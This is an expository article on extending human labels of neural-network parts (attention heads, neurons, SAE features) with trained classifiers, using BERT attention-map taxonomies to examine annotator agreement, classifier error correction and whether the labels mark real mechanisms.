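# Extending Human Labels of Neural Network Mechanisms with Trained Classifiers

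## What is labelled, and how a classifier extends the labels

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks. They often take a trained network apart, observe how each part behaves on many inputs, and sort the parts into types. The sorting needs human judgement, and a modern network has far more parts than people can judge. Some researchers therefore label a few hundred parts by hand, train a second, much smaller model on those labels, and use it to label the rest. The hand-labelled parts are the seed set, the fixed list of types with their definitions is the taxonomy, and the labels from the trained model are extended labels.

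Classifiers are appealing because they let researchers use a week of labelling to describe a whole network, for instance by estimating that a third of its attention patterns are of a certain type. How far to trust such an estimate is harder to judge and depends in large part on choices researchers make before they train the classifier.

### Attention heads, neurons and features

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and revises those vectors layer by layer. An attention head is a component that decides, for each token, which other tokens to take information from. It turns every token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v, compares the query of token i with the key of every token j, and converts the results into weights that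 add up to 1:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

The head's output for token i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

The base version of BERT, a language model from 2018, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 heads in total. For each word, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) treated the other word that a head weighted most as the head's prediction. For direct objects, head 8-10 predicted the correct verb 86.8% of the time. The best rule of the form "always choose the word two places to the left" was right 40.0% of the time.

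An attention map is the table of weights that one head assigns between all pairs of tokens in one input. The map shows a diagonal line if every token attends to the one before it, and a vertical stripe if all tokens attend to the same token. A new sentence gives a new map, which can look quite different, so labelling one map is not enough to label the head. In head 8-10, for example, words that are not nouns attend mostly to a separator token that marks the end of a stretch of text, so the map for a sentence with no direct objects would probably show little more than a stripe.

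A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation value at each token position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron whose value is high when the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If changing that value also pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things, it is fair to call it a neuron for blue. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, so no single label fits them.

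Researchers have tried to get around this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. An SAE takes an activation vector x from one layer and computes f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It then rebuilds x as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Training rewards a close match between x̂ and x and penalises using many items at once, so typically fewer than 1% of the entries of f are above zero for a given input. Each entry is a feature, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026), which describes a system where experts label some features and software labels the rest, gives two examples: a feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and one that activates on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve".

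One person could look through 144 heads in an afternoon, but those heads produce 144,000 maps on 1,000 texts. The problem is worse for SAEs. The one that Kim and colleagues examined has 16,384 features for a single layer of a single model, and others have 262,144. Their experts took between half a minute and a little over a minute per judgement. At one minute per feature, one annotator would need 273 hours, or about seven working weeks, to label the smaller SAE, and more than two years to label the larger one. Measuring agreement requires at least two annotators.

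### From a seed set to the whole network

Researchers first decide what counts as one item to label and what annotators will see. If annotators label individual attention maps, researchers also need a rule for turning those labels into one for the attention head, such as taking the most common label across many inputs. For a feature, annotators usually read snippets of text that activate it. Showing only the snippets with the strongest activation can make a feature look more consistent than it is, so it helps to include snippets with weaker activation too.

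Researchers tend to choose the categories by browsing examples. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) settled on five types of attention map after inspecting many of them, sorted about 400 by hand, and trained an image classifier on the result. Because every item needs a category, a taxonomy often includes a catch-all class for items that fit none of the other definitions. The members of this class have in common only that they lack the other patterns, so there is no reason to expect them to have similar functions in the network.

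A random seed set of 400 items represents the whole population but will include only about eight examples of a category that covers 2% of items. In active learning, people instead label the items whose categories an early version of the classifier predicts with the least confidence, so each label carries more information. But these items are unusually hard, so the classifier's score on them is a poor guide to its performance on the rest.

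The classifier can be quite simple. It takes either a picture of the item, such as an attention map, or a short list of summary numbers, and learns which inputs go with which labels. As Kim and colleagues state openly, this approach assumes that items with similar profiles belong in the same category. If two items of different kinds look the same in the chosen numbers, more labelling won't help the classifier tell them apart.

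Before using the classifier, researchers test it on labelled items held out from training. If maps from the same head are in both the training and test sets, the classifier can do well by recognising heads from training, and the score will overstate its performance on new heads. Finally, researchers run the classifier on all the unlabelled items and count the results.

Those counts can be wrong even when the classifier is decent. Suppose a category covers 10% of items, and the classifier finds 80% of its members but also includes 10% of the non-members. It will put 8% + 9% = 17% of all items in the category, nearly double the true share.

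### Scoring the classifier and the annotators

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out items on which the classifier matches the human label. Accuracy misleads when categories differ in size, because a classifier that always guesses a category covering 90% of items is 90% accurate. Researchers therefore often score each category separately. Precision is the share of items the classifier places in a category that belong there. Recall is the share of the category's items that the classifier finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it stays close to the lower of the two. With a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, for example, F1 is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all categories, so it counts a rare category as much as a common one.

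F1 scores can't be compared directly between categories that differ in how common they are, a problem that *Steering LLMs?* (2026) raises for matching SAE features to labels. If a category covers half the items, a classifier that labels every item positive has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. If the category covers a tenth of the items, the same classifier's F1 is 0.18. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore below this baseline for the first category and well above it for the second, so readers need to know how common each category is to interpret its score.

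Agreement between people has the same difficulty with unequal categories, and the usual remedy is Cohen's kappa. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains, kappa compares the observed agreement p_o between two annotators with the agreement p_e that they would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than expected by chance.

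In each of these two cases, a pair of annotators each look at 100 attention maps and decide whether each map belongs to a category. In the left column, each annotator says yes to 50 maps, and in the right column, each says yes to 10.

| | Category used 50% of the time | Category used 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 5 |
| Only the first says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 10 | 5 |
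| Both say no | 40 | 85 |
| Observed agreement p_o | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement p_e | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

The pair with the higher raw agreement has the lower kappa because its two annotators agree on only five of the 15 maps that at least one of them put in the rare category. Nearly all of their 90% agreement comes from maps that neither put in that category. If we treat the first annotator's labels as the truth and the second's as a classifier's predictions, the rare category has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.5, while overall accuracy is 90%.

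Some statisticians consider this behaviour a defect and call it the kappa paradox, because kappa can be low even when observed agreement is high. James suggests Gwet's AC1 as an alternative, which computes chance agreement differently and is more stable when some categories are much more common than others. But in a taxonomy of network parts the rare category is often the interesting one, so a statistic that penalizes disagreement about it seems appropriate. The small sample is a more serious problem. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.44 above runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.77, or from hardly any agreement to quite a lot.

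### Errors that annotators share

Even if a classifier matches 90% of the held-out labels, other people might have given different labels (a problem of reliability), and the categories might not mark real differences in how the network computes (a problem of validity). The labels might also fail on other inputs, under another way of measuring the same part, or in another model, which are all forms of distribution shift.

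Kappa measures reliability, and only to a limited extent. James stresses that agreement shows only consistency, because oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement on the wrong labels. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had pairs of students mark which sentences in TED talks express an evaluation. On talks about entertainment, the students agreed with each other about as well as on any other subject, with a kappa of at least 0.51. When the researchers added a senior linguist's labels, agreement on entertainment fell to among the lowest of the eleven subjects. The students had apparently settled on a common reading that the expert did not share. With one expert and forty sentences per subject, the study is weak evidence about entertainment talks, but it clearly illustrates the risk.

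In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta simulated what happens when a classifier learns from such labels, because in a simulation the true labels are known. They generated 3,000 items, each with one observable property and one of five true labels, and corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items, using the corrupted labels, and scored it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted labels and the true ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of corruption, with kappa ranging from 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of the link between property and label.

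When the simulated coder made random mistakes, the network was more accurate than its measured score. Random mistakes contain no pattern to learn, so the network learned the true relationship and was marked wrong wherever the test label was wrong. When the coder overused one of the five labels, the measured score could be too high. The network learned the overuse, and the test labels contained it too, so repeating the coder's error counted as correct. With a very strong link between property and label, this inflation appeared once kappa fell below about 0.55. With a moderate or strong link, it appeared at kappas from 0.67 to 0.8, which researchers in the field commonly tolerate, and with a weak link it could appear above 0.8.

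Suppose that 20 of 100 held-out attention maps combine a bright vertical stripe with a faint diagonal. These 20 meet the definition of "mixed", but the annotators overlook the diagonal and label them all "vertical". A classifier that has learned this error matches the annotators' labels on all 20 and on 75 of the other 80, so its measured accuracy is 95% but its true accuracy is 75%. The error doesn't lower the annotators' kappa, because they all make it.

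Real labelling errors seem to be mostly systematic, which is the harmful kind. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) confirmed through human checks that the noise in widely used datasets is mainly systematic mislabelling. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that models tolerate even large amounts of uniform noise but are less robust to human mistakes, which depend on the content of the text and can therefore be learned. Holding out a test set does not solve this problem. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warns that if the same process labelled all the data, the test items contain the same systematic errors as the training items.

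Reidsma and Carletta suggest checking whether two coders' labels are still associated on the items where they disagree. An association would reveal a pattern in the disagreement. This check is useful, but it cannot catch a habit that both coders share. A stronger remedy is a clean test set, labelled more carefully or by better-qualified people. Such a set is hard to get for the inside of a neural network, because nobody has an answer key for what a feature or a head is for.

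### Whether a category marks a mechanism

Even perfectly consistent labels might describe only how a part looks, and the parts themselves may be the wrong units to label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) argues that networks do not naturally divide into neurons and heads, because both can be polysemantic and a network may spread one representation over several heads or layers. A taxonomy of heads could then be orderly and reliable but still fail to match the units that matter.

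The other worry is about evidence for what a part does. A common test is ablation, switching a part off to see how the network's behaviour changes. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes a group of five heads in the language model Qwen that look like a mechanism for calculating with clock times. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on time problems and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of problem. Information about the task could be read from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's normal activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the ablation damage.

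That head had passed three tests of its role, enough for most people to label it, but it failed a fourth. Quirke copied its activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. If the head carried the instruction to add, the model should have moved towards the sum. The log-probability of the addition problem's answer did rise, by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both problems used the same operation. The activation carried over general context rather than the instruction to add. Quirke ran the full test on only about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task, and does not rule out that some component holds a portable instruction.

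A classifier's test score involves no intervention on the network, so it is weaker evidence of a mechanism than the results of ablating a head, restoring its activation or copying that activation into another problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that high predictive accuracy does not by itself establish a mechanism that one could manipulate. For example, a classifier can predict the label "diagonal" correctly for every map in BERT without showing whether the diagonal affects what BERT does.

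### Whether the labels hold elsewhere

Held-out items normally come from the same pool as the training items, with the same model, the same kind of text, and the same way of turning a part of the model into a picture. But classifiers are often used to label items from outside that pool.

New inputs are the smallest change, but a head may still show one pattern on pairs of sentences and another on single ones. For SAE features, the data matters before labelling starts, because the dictionary depends on what the SAE was trained on. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text have one. If a dictionary lacks that feature, its labels will have no entry for refusal, however good the labelling.

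A head's label can also depend on how the head is measured, even when the network and the text stay the same. An attention weight measures how much a head draws on the vector at some position, but by the middle layers that vector already mixes information from many tokens. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) compared ordinary attention maps with maps of how much each original input token contributes to a head's output. The ordinary maps showed the five types that Kovaleva and colleagues had described. In the contribution maps, the vertical and diagonal patterns faded, and heads of those types behaved much like the ones in the catch-all class. Only the block pattern, in which tokens attend within their own sentence, remained visible, and only up to layer 4. Some of the categories therefore describe the attention weights but not how information flows from the input.

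A labelled part of one model may not exist in another. The same problem can arise within a single model, because training a second SAE on the same activations from a different random start gives a different dictionary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a feature stable if every other SAE in the comparison contains a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7), and unstable if none does. A label on an unstable feature therefore has no matching feature to transfer to. The study trains a classifier to predict whether a feature is stable or unstable. A formula assigns these stability labels, so human disagreement does not affect them. Features with a match in some but not all of the other SAEs get no stability label and are excluded, so the classifier's score covers only the clear cases.

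## Five attention patterns in BERT, learned from 400 hand-labelled maps

By 2019, models like BERT topped the language benchmarks, and a popular explanation was that their attention heads had learned useful relations between words. Kovaleva and colleagues wanted to know how many heads could plausibly be doing this in a model trained for a practical task. They took BERT-base and several tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes judging sentiment, spotting paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned the model for each task by continuing its training on examples of that task.

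### Five shapes and 400 labels

The taxonomy sorts attention maps by how they look. Each row of a map represents a token that is attending, and each column represents a token it can attend to.

| Class | What the map looks like | What the tokens attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | One or a few bright columns | The same token, usually a special one |
| Diagonal | A bright diagonal line | The previous or next token |
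| Vertical + diagonal | Both at once | A mixture of the two |
| Block | Bright squares | All tokens of their own sentence, fairly evenly |
| Heterogeneous | No distinct structure | Varies with the input |

The special tokens are the separator and a classification token, which comes at the start of the input and whose final vector BERT uses for the task's answer. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the vertical stripes fell mostly on these two tokens, not on words with a particular grammatical role.

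To build the seed set, they fed random examples from the tasks into the fine-tuned models and sorted about 400 of the maps by hand. About 30% were vertical, which leaves roughly 280 maps for the other four classes. They then trained a network with eight convolutional layers, a standard design for recognising images, to predict the class from the map. It reached an F1 score of 0.86, and they used it to estimate the share of each class on each task. The heterogeneous share ranged from 32% on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs, to 61% on QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora. Both are paraphrase tasks, so the gap probably has more to do with the texts (their length, for instance) than with the linguistic skill required.

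The classifier's score of 0.86 is hard to interpret because Kovaleva and colleagues report it "on the annotated dataset" and don't mention a held-out split. The classifier may have been trained on the same maps it was scored on. A network of this kind can usually memorise 400 pictures, which would push a training score close to 1, so 0.86 looks more like a score on unseen maps. But if they held out a fifth of the data, the test set had only about 80 maps, and the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 86% would run from roughly 78% to 94%.

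They also don't report how many people labelled the maps or how often those people agreed. The acknowledgements thank one person for help with annotation. Some labels must have been matters of judgement. A map with a blurry diagonal, for example, could be diagonal or heterogeneous. Without a measure of agreement such as kappa, we can't tell whether a second annotator would have labelled the maps the same way. The F1 score measures how well a network reproduces one set of labels, which may be one person's.

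The inference from maps to heads is also loose. In a blog post that TOPBOTS republished, the team concluded that at least a third of BERT's heads simply attend to the two special tokens, but the classifier labelled individual maps. If a third of all maps are vertical, a third of the heads might produce vertical maps on every input, or every head might produce them on a third of its inputs. Telling these very different networks apart requires a count of classes for each head.

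### The catch-all class as an upper bound

The heterogeneous class is a catch-all, so any attention map fits the taxonomy, even one of random noise. The classifier's ability to label every map is therefore not evidence that BERT's attention comes in five kinds.

Vig (2019) had already described six attention patterns in *Deconstructing BERT*, after looking through the heads of BERT-base with a visualisation tool. Three of them fit the five classes. Attention to the next word and attention to the previous word are both diagonal, and attention to special tokens is vertical. The other three depend on what the words mean. Tokens attend to identical or related words anywhere in the input, to identical or related words in the other sentence, or to words that help predict them, as "straw" and "berries" do in "strawberries". These three have no classes of their own, so their maps would mostly end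 up in the catch-all heterogeneous class. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed two heads that match words shared by both sentences. A sixth class for such heads would have been more interesting than the vertical one, though harder to recognise from a picture without the words.

Vig warned that visualisations can be like Rorschach tests and called the patterns preliminary observations. Others found the five shapes again in new maps, along with some that the scheme doesn't name. *Table Search Using a Deep Contextualized Language Model* (2020) applied BERT to finding relevant tables, a task whose input contains many separators. The maps of a random example included all five classes, but also some that looked like scatter plots and some that looked like grids. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), which groups maps without human labels, likewise concludes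 that the field needs a more detailed taxonomy.

Merging patterns can also hide differences. *Telling BERT's full story* measured the distance and direction of each head's attention, and found that heads in the early layers attend mostly to earlier tokens while heads in the later layers attend mostly to later ones. The diagonal class combines "previous word" and "next word", so the class counts can't show this change with depth.

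Kovaleva and colleagues call the share of heterogeneous maps an upper bound on the share of heads that could capture meaningful structure beyond neighbouring words and special tokens. A head that tracks, say, the link between a verb and a distant subject has to produce different maps for different sentences, so its maps should be heterogeneous. But many heterogeneous maps may capture no such structure, so the true share may be lower.

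We don't know how much lower, but one of the team's experiments suggests the difference could be large. According to the blog post, they took 473 short sentences from FrameNet, a database that marks relations of meaning, such as the one between an emotion and the person who feels it. They kept only sentences in which the related words were at least two tokens apart, and looked for heads that put high weight on those pairs. Two of the 144 heads stood out. The experiment covered only one kind of relation, and other heads may track others.

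The bound also isn't strict, because meaningful attention can take one of the named shapes. Related words in English are often adjacent, and Kovaleva and colleagues found that the heads that seemed to track syntax tended to have diagonal maps. Their wording accounts for this by excluding adjacency, so 32% isn't a ceiling on all linguistic attention. A head can also be meaningful on some inputs and not on others. Head 8-10, the direct-object head, would probably count as vertical on a sentence with no direct object.

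### Correcting a share for classifier error

Even as an estimate of how many maps look heterogeneous, 32% needs a correction, because the classifier makes mistakes in both directions. Let p be the true share of a class and q the share that the classifier reports. The true positive rate, TPR, is another name for recall, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the fraction of non-members that the classifier wrongly includes. The reported share is then

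q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

and solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, which is the same statistical problem. The estimator works only if the classifier beats random guessing, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes as TPR > FPR.

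Kovaleva and colleagues don't give a TPR or FPR for the heterogeneous class, so the rates below are illustrative, with an assumed TPR of 0.86 and two possible values of the FPR.

| Assumed FPR | True share if q = 32% (MRPC) | True share if q = 61% (QQP) | Gap between the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33% | 69% | 36 points |
| 0.15 | 24% | 65% | 41 points |

With the higher FPR, the classifier overstates the share on MRPC and understates it on QQP. Lee and colleagues show that the two kinds of error cancel when the true share equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 52% here. False positives outnumber missed members when the true share is below that value, and are outnumbered when it is above. An imperfect classifier therefore shifts all shares towards the same value, which makes tasks look more alike than they are.

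Readers cannot work out the missing rates from the F1 score, because many pairs of rates give the same F1. Suppose that 40% of maps are truly heterogeneous. A classifier that finds 75.4% of them and never includes a wrong map has an F1 of 0.86 for the class, and it labels 30% of all maps heterogeneous. A classifier that finds all of them but also includes 21.7% of the other maps has the same F1, and it labels 53% heterogeneous. The published 0.86 is even less informative, because it is one number for five classes. To correct the shares, a reader would need the confusion matrix, which counts how often the classifier gave each label to maps of each true class.

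The rates themselves come from a limited number of labelled maps, which adds uncertainty. If the classifier labels n new maps, and people have checked its rates on m₁ members and m₀ non-members of the class, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected share as

Var(p) ≈ [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

Labelling more maps by machine shrinks only the first term. With a huge n and all 400 hand-labelled maps (160 of them heterogeneous) used to measure the rates, the 95% interval around the corrected 24% for MRPC would still be about 5 points either way. With 80 hand-labelled maps in the same proportions, it would be about 12 points either way, from 12% to 36%.

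Researchers elsewhere now correct for a classifier's errors often enough that it is reasonable to expect the same of a taxonomy paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review by AI, GPT-5.4 classified pairs of points from different reviewers as similar or not. Against human labels for 164 of the pairs, its true positive rate was 61/70 (0.871) and its false positive rate was 3/94 (0.032). The study used these rates to correct its shares, and resampled both the papers and the rates for confidence intervals. It also states that the correction assumes the same rates across all 65,704 pairs.

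That assumption is the weak point when researchers use one classifier on several tasks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested it on two language models' answers to biology questions. One AI grader had a TPR − FPR of 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Using the same rates for both models can reverse their ranking, and in Fiedler's data one such comparison ranked the better model lower with high confidence. An error in the rates also matters more when TPR − FPR is small, because the formula divides by it.

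For BERT, at least part of the gap between MRPC and QQP is probably real, because the classifier's error rates would have to differ greatly between the two tasks to explain all of it. For example, if both tasks had a true share of 45%, the classifier would give 32% with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.01, and 61% with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.33.

### Stripes that carry little information

The vertical class raises another problem, which better labelling wouldn't solve. A bright stripe shows that a head gives most of its weight to one token, but *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this token often doesn't matter much to the head's output. The output is a weighted sum of vectors f(x_j), one computed from each token j. If f(x_j) is very short, token j adds almost nothing, even if its weight α_ij is large. The paper therefore proposed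 measuring the length of the whole product, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, which researchers call norm-weighted attention.

They computed it for BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. The separator received very large weights, but its vectors were short, so its contribution was small. Larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the classification token and only −0.06 for ordinary words. Clark and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that a head attends to the separator as a "no-op" when its function doesn't apply. The short vectors explain how this works. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing, but it can put its weight on a token that contributes little.

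Researchers call such tokens attention sinks and have also found them in other models. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that in the simplest case, where a head puts all its weight on one token, the head's output can be zero only if that token's value vector is zero. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have confirmed small value vectors for sinks in BERT, in the language models LLaMA and OLMo, and in ViT, a transformer for images. How training produces these small vectors is still unclear. Of the five classes, the vertical one therefore has the strongest evidence for a mechanism, but that evidence is the length of the value vectors, which an attention map doesn't show.

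This also complicates an ablation experiment by Kovaleva and colleagues. To disable one head at a time, they replaced its attention weights with uniform ones, so that every token attended equally to all tokens. On average, the fine-tuned models did slightly better with a random head disabled this way, and also with either of the two heads that had stood out on FrameNet disabled. The team took this as a sign that BERT has many more heads than it needs. But uniform attention doesn't turn a head off. If a head normally attends to the separator and adds almost nothing, uniform weights make it add the average of all the tokens' vectors, which could be a larger output than before. The experiment shows that BERT can do without the head's usual choice of tokens, but it gives less evidence about what happens when the head is off.

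### New labels and a test against pruning

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) reused the 400 labels in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. Rogers and Rumshisky had also worked on the original study. The three reasoned that if BERT succeeds because some heads capture linguistic relations, the heads it can't do without should be heterogeneous more often than the rest.

To find those heads, they fine-tuned BERT on nine GLUE tasks with five random starts each. They estimated each head's importance from how sensitive the model's error was to switching it off, then removed the least important heads, repeating this as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance. They called heads that remained with all five random starts "super-survivors". Separately, they trained a six-layer classifier on the 400 maps and used it to label maps from every head. The classifier reached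 an F1 of 0.81.

Because of the result on vector lengths, the researchers also wanted to classify norm-weighted maps. These look different from ordinary maps, so they labelled 600 of them by hand with the same five classes and trained a separate classifier. It scored only 0.74, despite having 50% more labels than the first. Either the five shapes are harder to tell apart in norm-weighted maps, or people label them less consistently, and there's no way to know which without a measure of labelling agreement. Both classifiers' scores are averages weighted by class size, so they may hide poor results on rare classes. Both are also reported "on annotated data", again with no description of a held-out split.

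Being a super-survivor had almost no correlation with having heterogeneous maps (0.015 for ordinary attention and 0.025 for norm-weighted attention). Classifier error can't explain this, because a true correlation of 0.30 would still show up as about 0.21 with the illustrative TPR of 0.86 and FPR of 0.15, if errors were unrelated to survival. Survival is partly luck, which is a better reason to doubt the result. Agreement on which heads to keep was poor across the five random starts, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) between 0.15 and 0.32 depending on the task. Most heads had similarly low importance, so the procedure could have removed almost any of them.

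Even so, the result counts against using the heterogeneous class as a sign that a head matters. In ordinary attention, the super-survivors had more block and vertical maps than BERT's heads as a whole, and many important heads were diagonal. Prasanna and colleagues call the heterogeneous share only a "crude upper bound" on interpretable patterns, and note that linguistic information might be encoded in combinations of heads, which labelling single heads would not reveal.

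Norm-weighting also changed the class counts. Diagonal maps became more common and mixed ones rarer, as expected if the stripe fades and leaves the diagonal. Block maps also became rarer, and Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the classifier now labelled them heterogeneous. For three tasks, though, the super-survivors still had many vertical maps, so not every stripe is a no-op.

### Weights that cannot affect the output

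Another way to correct attention maps relies on the fact that, on long inputs, many different sets of attention weights give exactly the same output (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019, *On Identifiability in Transformers*). Each head in BERT-base gives each token a value vector of 64 numbers. If the input has more than 64 tokens, some of these vectors must be linear combinations of others, and the head can shift weight between them without changing its output.

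If two tokens have identical value vectors, attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same output as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so the apparent preference for one token has no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues split the attention matrix into a part A∥, which gives zero when multiplied by the value vectors, and a remainder A⊥, which produces the whole output. They call A⊥ effective attention. In the example above, the effective weights are 0.5 and 0.5. A token whose value vector is exactly zero has an effective weight of zero. On the Wikipedia passages, the peak of attention on the separator in the middle layers disappeared when Brunner and colleagues removed A∥.

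Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, then tested how this affects the five classes. They obtained the original code and classifier weights from Kovaleva's team, fine-tuned BERT on five GLUE tasks, and classified both the ordinary and the effective attention maps. The percentages below are in that order.

| Task | Vertical | Vertical + diagonal | Diagonal | Block | Heterogeneous |
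|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 27.9 → 11.5 | 15.2 → 2.8 | 7.4 → 12.8 | 4.5 → 32.6 | 45.1 → 40.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 31.8 → 13.0 | 14.9 → 3.6 | 10.2 → 17.4 | 3.4 → 25.5 | 39.8 → 40.4 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 27.9 → 5.1 | 15.2 → 3.4 | 7.4 → 15.8 | 4.7 → 29.3 | 45.1 → 46.4 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 17.6 → 14.6 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 6.1 → 11.5 | 38.5 → 33.8 | 37.8 → 39.4 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 35.5 → 13.6 | 1.8 → 0.6 | 8.2 → 10.3 | 4.0 → 36.0 | 50.4 → 39.4 |

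The share of vertical maps fell on all five tasks, and by more than half on four of them. Sun and Marasović conclude that effective attention puts little weight on the separator and is better suited to finding linguistic features. The fall in vertical maps fits the other evidence on the separator. The rise in block maps is harder to trust, because the classifier was trained only on ordinary maps. Effective weights can be negative or greater than 1, so these maps differ in kind from its training data, and nobody labelled any of them by hand to check its results. Norm-weighting, which also reduces the separator's weight, made block maps rarer.

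Some of the numbers for ordinary attention are also odd. The heterogeneous share on MRPC is 39.8%, against 32% in the original study, although both used the same classifier. If each study classified 1,000 maps, sampling error would be about 3 points either way, too little to explain the difference. A different fine-tuning run is also unlikely to explain it, because Prasanna and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changes the class shares. The rows for RTE and QNLI match to the decimal in four of five classes, which suggests a copying error. On SST-2, whose inputs are single sentences, the classifier labelled 38.5% of maps "block", a class that the taxonomy defines for pairs of sentences. The classifier may have learned to treat evenly bright areas as blocks, and so applied the label to maps that are evenly bright all over. Whatever the cause, the label means something different on this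 task, which is the sort of shift in error rates that Fiedler warns about.

Input length raises a further doubt. Brunner and colleagues show that effective and ordinary attention are identical for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens, and the average example in their MRPC data has 58. Many MRPC maps should therefore not have changed, which is hard to reconcile with a fall in the vertical share from 31.8% to 13.0%. Padding may explain this. Software often fills short inputs with blank tokens up to a fixed length, and Sun and Marasović set a maximum of 128. If they included the blanks in the calculation, part of the change would come from tokens that aren't in the text.

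*Telling BERT's full story* avoids this problem by using only inputs of up to 64 tokens, where all the weights count. As its comparison of the two kinds of map showed, vertical and diagonal patterns still fade when one traces a head's output back to the original words. The study measures the contribution of input token i to a head's output o_j at position j by the size of the gradient, which is how much the output would change if the token's vector changed slightly:

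c_ij = ‖∂o_j/∂e_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂o_j/∂e_k‖

Within a single layer, this measure agrees well with the attention weights, with a correlation above 0.85 for 90% of heads. The agreement drops quickly when the measure is traced back to the input. After four layers the correlation is below 0.5 for most heads, and in each of the last four layers the median is below 0.25. By then, even a head that attends only to a neighbouring token takes in information from the whole text.

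The class of a map therefore depends on how one measures attention. The same head on the same sentence can be vertical by its weights, diagonal once one accounts for vector lengths, and close to heterogeneous once one traces its output to the input. Classifying weights is legitimate because they describe which positions a head reads from. But the claim that interested people in 2019 was that a large part of BERT's attention contributes little information, and the 400 labels can't support that claim without further measurements.

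Researchers disagree about what the stripes mean. Kobayashi and colleagues hold that a head that attends to the separator collects almost nothing. *Telling BERT's full story* proposes that BERT stores general context in the separator, and that the head collects this context. Both could be right, because the contributions c_ij add up to 1 for every output, however small the output is. A head could produce a nearly empty output and still draw the little it contains from all over the text. Identifying such heads would require measuring the length of their outputs, since two heads with identical stripes can have separator vectors of very different lengths.

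## Neuron descriptions learned from 60,000 human annotations: MILAN

The five types of attention map left a large catch-all class because researchers had to choose the types in advance. Researchers studying image networks had the same problem with a much longer list. They first matched neurons to more than a thousand named concepts, then replaced the list with a model trained to describe each neuron in free text.

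### Matching neurons to a fixed list

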